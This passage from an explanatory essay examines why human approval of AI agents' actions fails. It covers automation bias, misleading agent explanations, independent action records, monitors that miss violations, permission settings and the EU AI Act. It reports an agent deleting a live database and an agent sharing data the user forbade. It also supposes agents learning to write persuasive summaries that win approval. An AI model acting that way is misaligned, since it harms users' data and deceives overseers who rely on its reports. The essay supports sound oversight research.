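Google's engineers wrote Chrome's warnings, and the owner of the suspicious site could not change the wording. An AI agent, however, may write both the command and the sentence explaining why the command is harmless.

The closest precedent in security is phishing, where the attacker supplies both the message and the reasons to trust it. An AI agent, however, can mislead without intending to. If it has mistaken the only copy of the customer records for a spare, its explanation will contain the same mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display had this problem. When the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick beside it. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the participants' false confidence.

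Mitchell and colleagues also raise a risk that browser warnings don't have. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, an agent could learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened, but something similar already happens in phishing, where attackers keep using the lures that get clicks.

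The best defence is to show people facts that the agent didn't write. Staff at the English health authority did something similar when they rang callers back on a number from their own phone book. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built an approval screen from an independent record of the agent's actions. Their participants approved 24% of unsafe requests with this screen, against 55% with an ordinary prompt. However, the monitor meant to supply such facts missed about 11% of violations in a separate test. Anthropic likewise keeps the agent's messages away from the model that approves its actions, so that the agent can't persuade that model to approve them.

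A reviewer can use independent records to check facts such as which file is going to whom, but the hospital's IT manager can't use them to judge whether the new encryption method is sound. For work like that, the reviewer must again rely on an explanation from the agent or another expert.

### Changing what people are asked to do

One response is to keep approval prompts only for actions that could do serious harm. Suppose that one action in 2,000 is harmful, as in the earlier invented example, and that auto mode performs at its first published rates. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about 40 harmless ones and four of the five harmful ones. A person who spent 20 seconds on each action could review the blocked ones in about 15 minutes, compared with more than 55 hours for all 10,000. About one in eleven of the blocked actions would be harmful.

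The fifth harmful action would go ahead without anyone seeing it. Software that sorts actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the report from data that the user had told it not to share.

Another response is to have people set limits in advance and audit the results afterwards. A rule that an agent may read only one folder is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But people loosen limits for the same reason that they click through prompts. By Anthropic's count in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that let Claude Code run any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. Wang and colleagues trace a 2025 incident, in which an agent from the software company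 Replit deleted a live database, to settings that gave it access to live systems during development work. Audits can find loose settings like these, but they can't restore records that have already been deleted.

Mitchell and colleagues want to protect the reviewers' own abilities. Among other things, they propose that people:

- record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation;
- face planted errors, with a break or retraining for those who miss them;
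- regularly do the underlying work without AI; and
- don't review output whose approval would benefit them.

They argue that better tools are necessary but won't solve the problem alone, because an explanation is only useful to someone who still has the skill and attention to question it. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that tracking how well people review is a form of workplace surveillance. Most of the measures come from research on other kinds of automation, so their effect on the oversight of agents is largely unknown.

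These proposals are mostly compatible. An organisation could limit what an agent can reach, let software pass the routine actions, and give the remaining decisions to people who have the time and skill to make them. The main disagreement is over how much skill to preserve. Reviewers who only need to say what they want can stay competent without much practice, but if they must also catch technical errors that software misses, somebody has to pay for them to keep doing the work by hand.

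### A legal duty to oversee

European law already relies on people being able to do some of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside these rules. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

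Awareness is a weak remedy on its own, as Manzey's experiment with failing automation suggests.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argued that such rules make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. They give legal backing to Elish's moral crumple zone, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, cite the official who signs off each decision as a safeguard, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

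A defender of Article 14 could answer that its demand for effective oversight rules out a token signature, and that without a legal duty some organisations would have nobody able to stop the system. That answer depends on how regulators test for effectiveness. Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit their case for public review. A prompt that 86% of testers click through would fail that test, even if the official responsible understood automation bias well.
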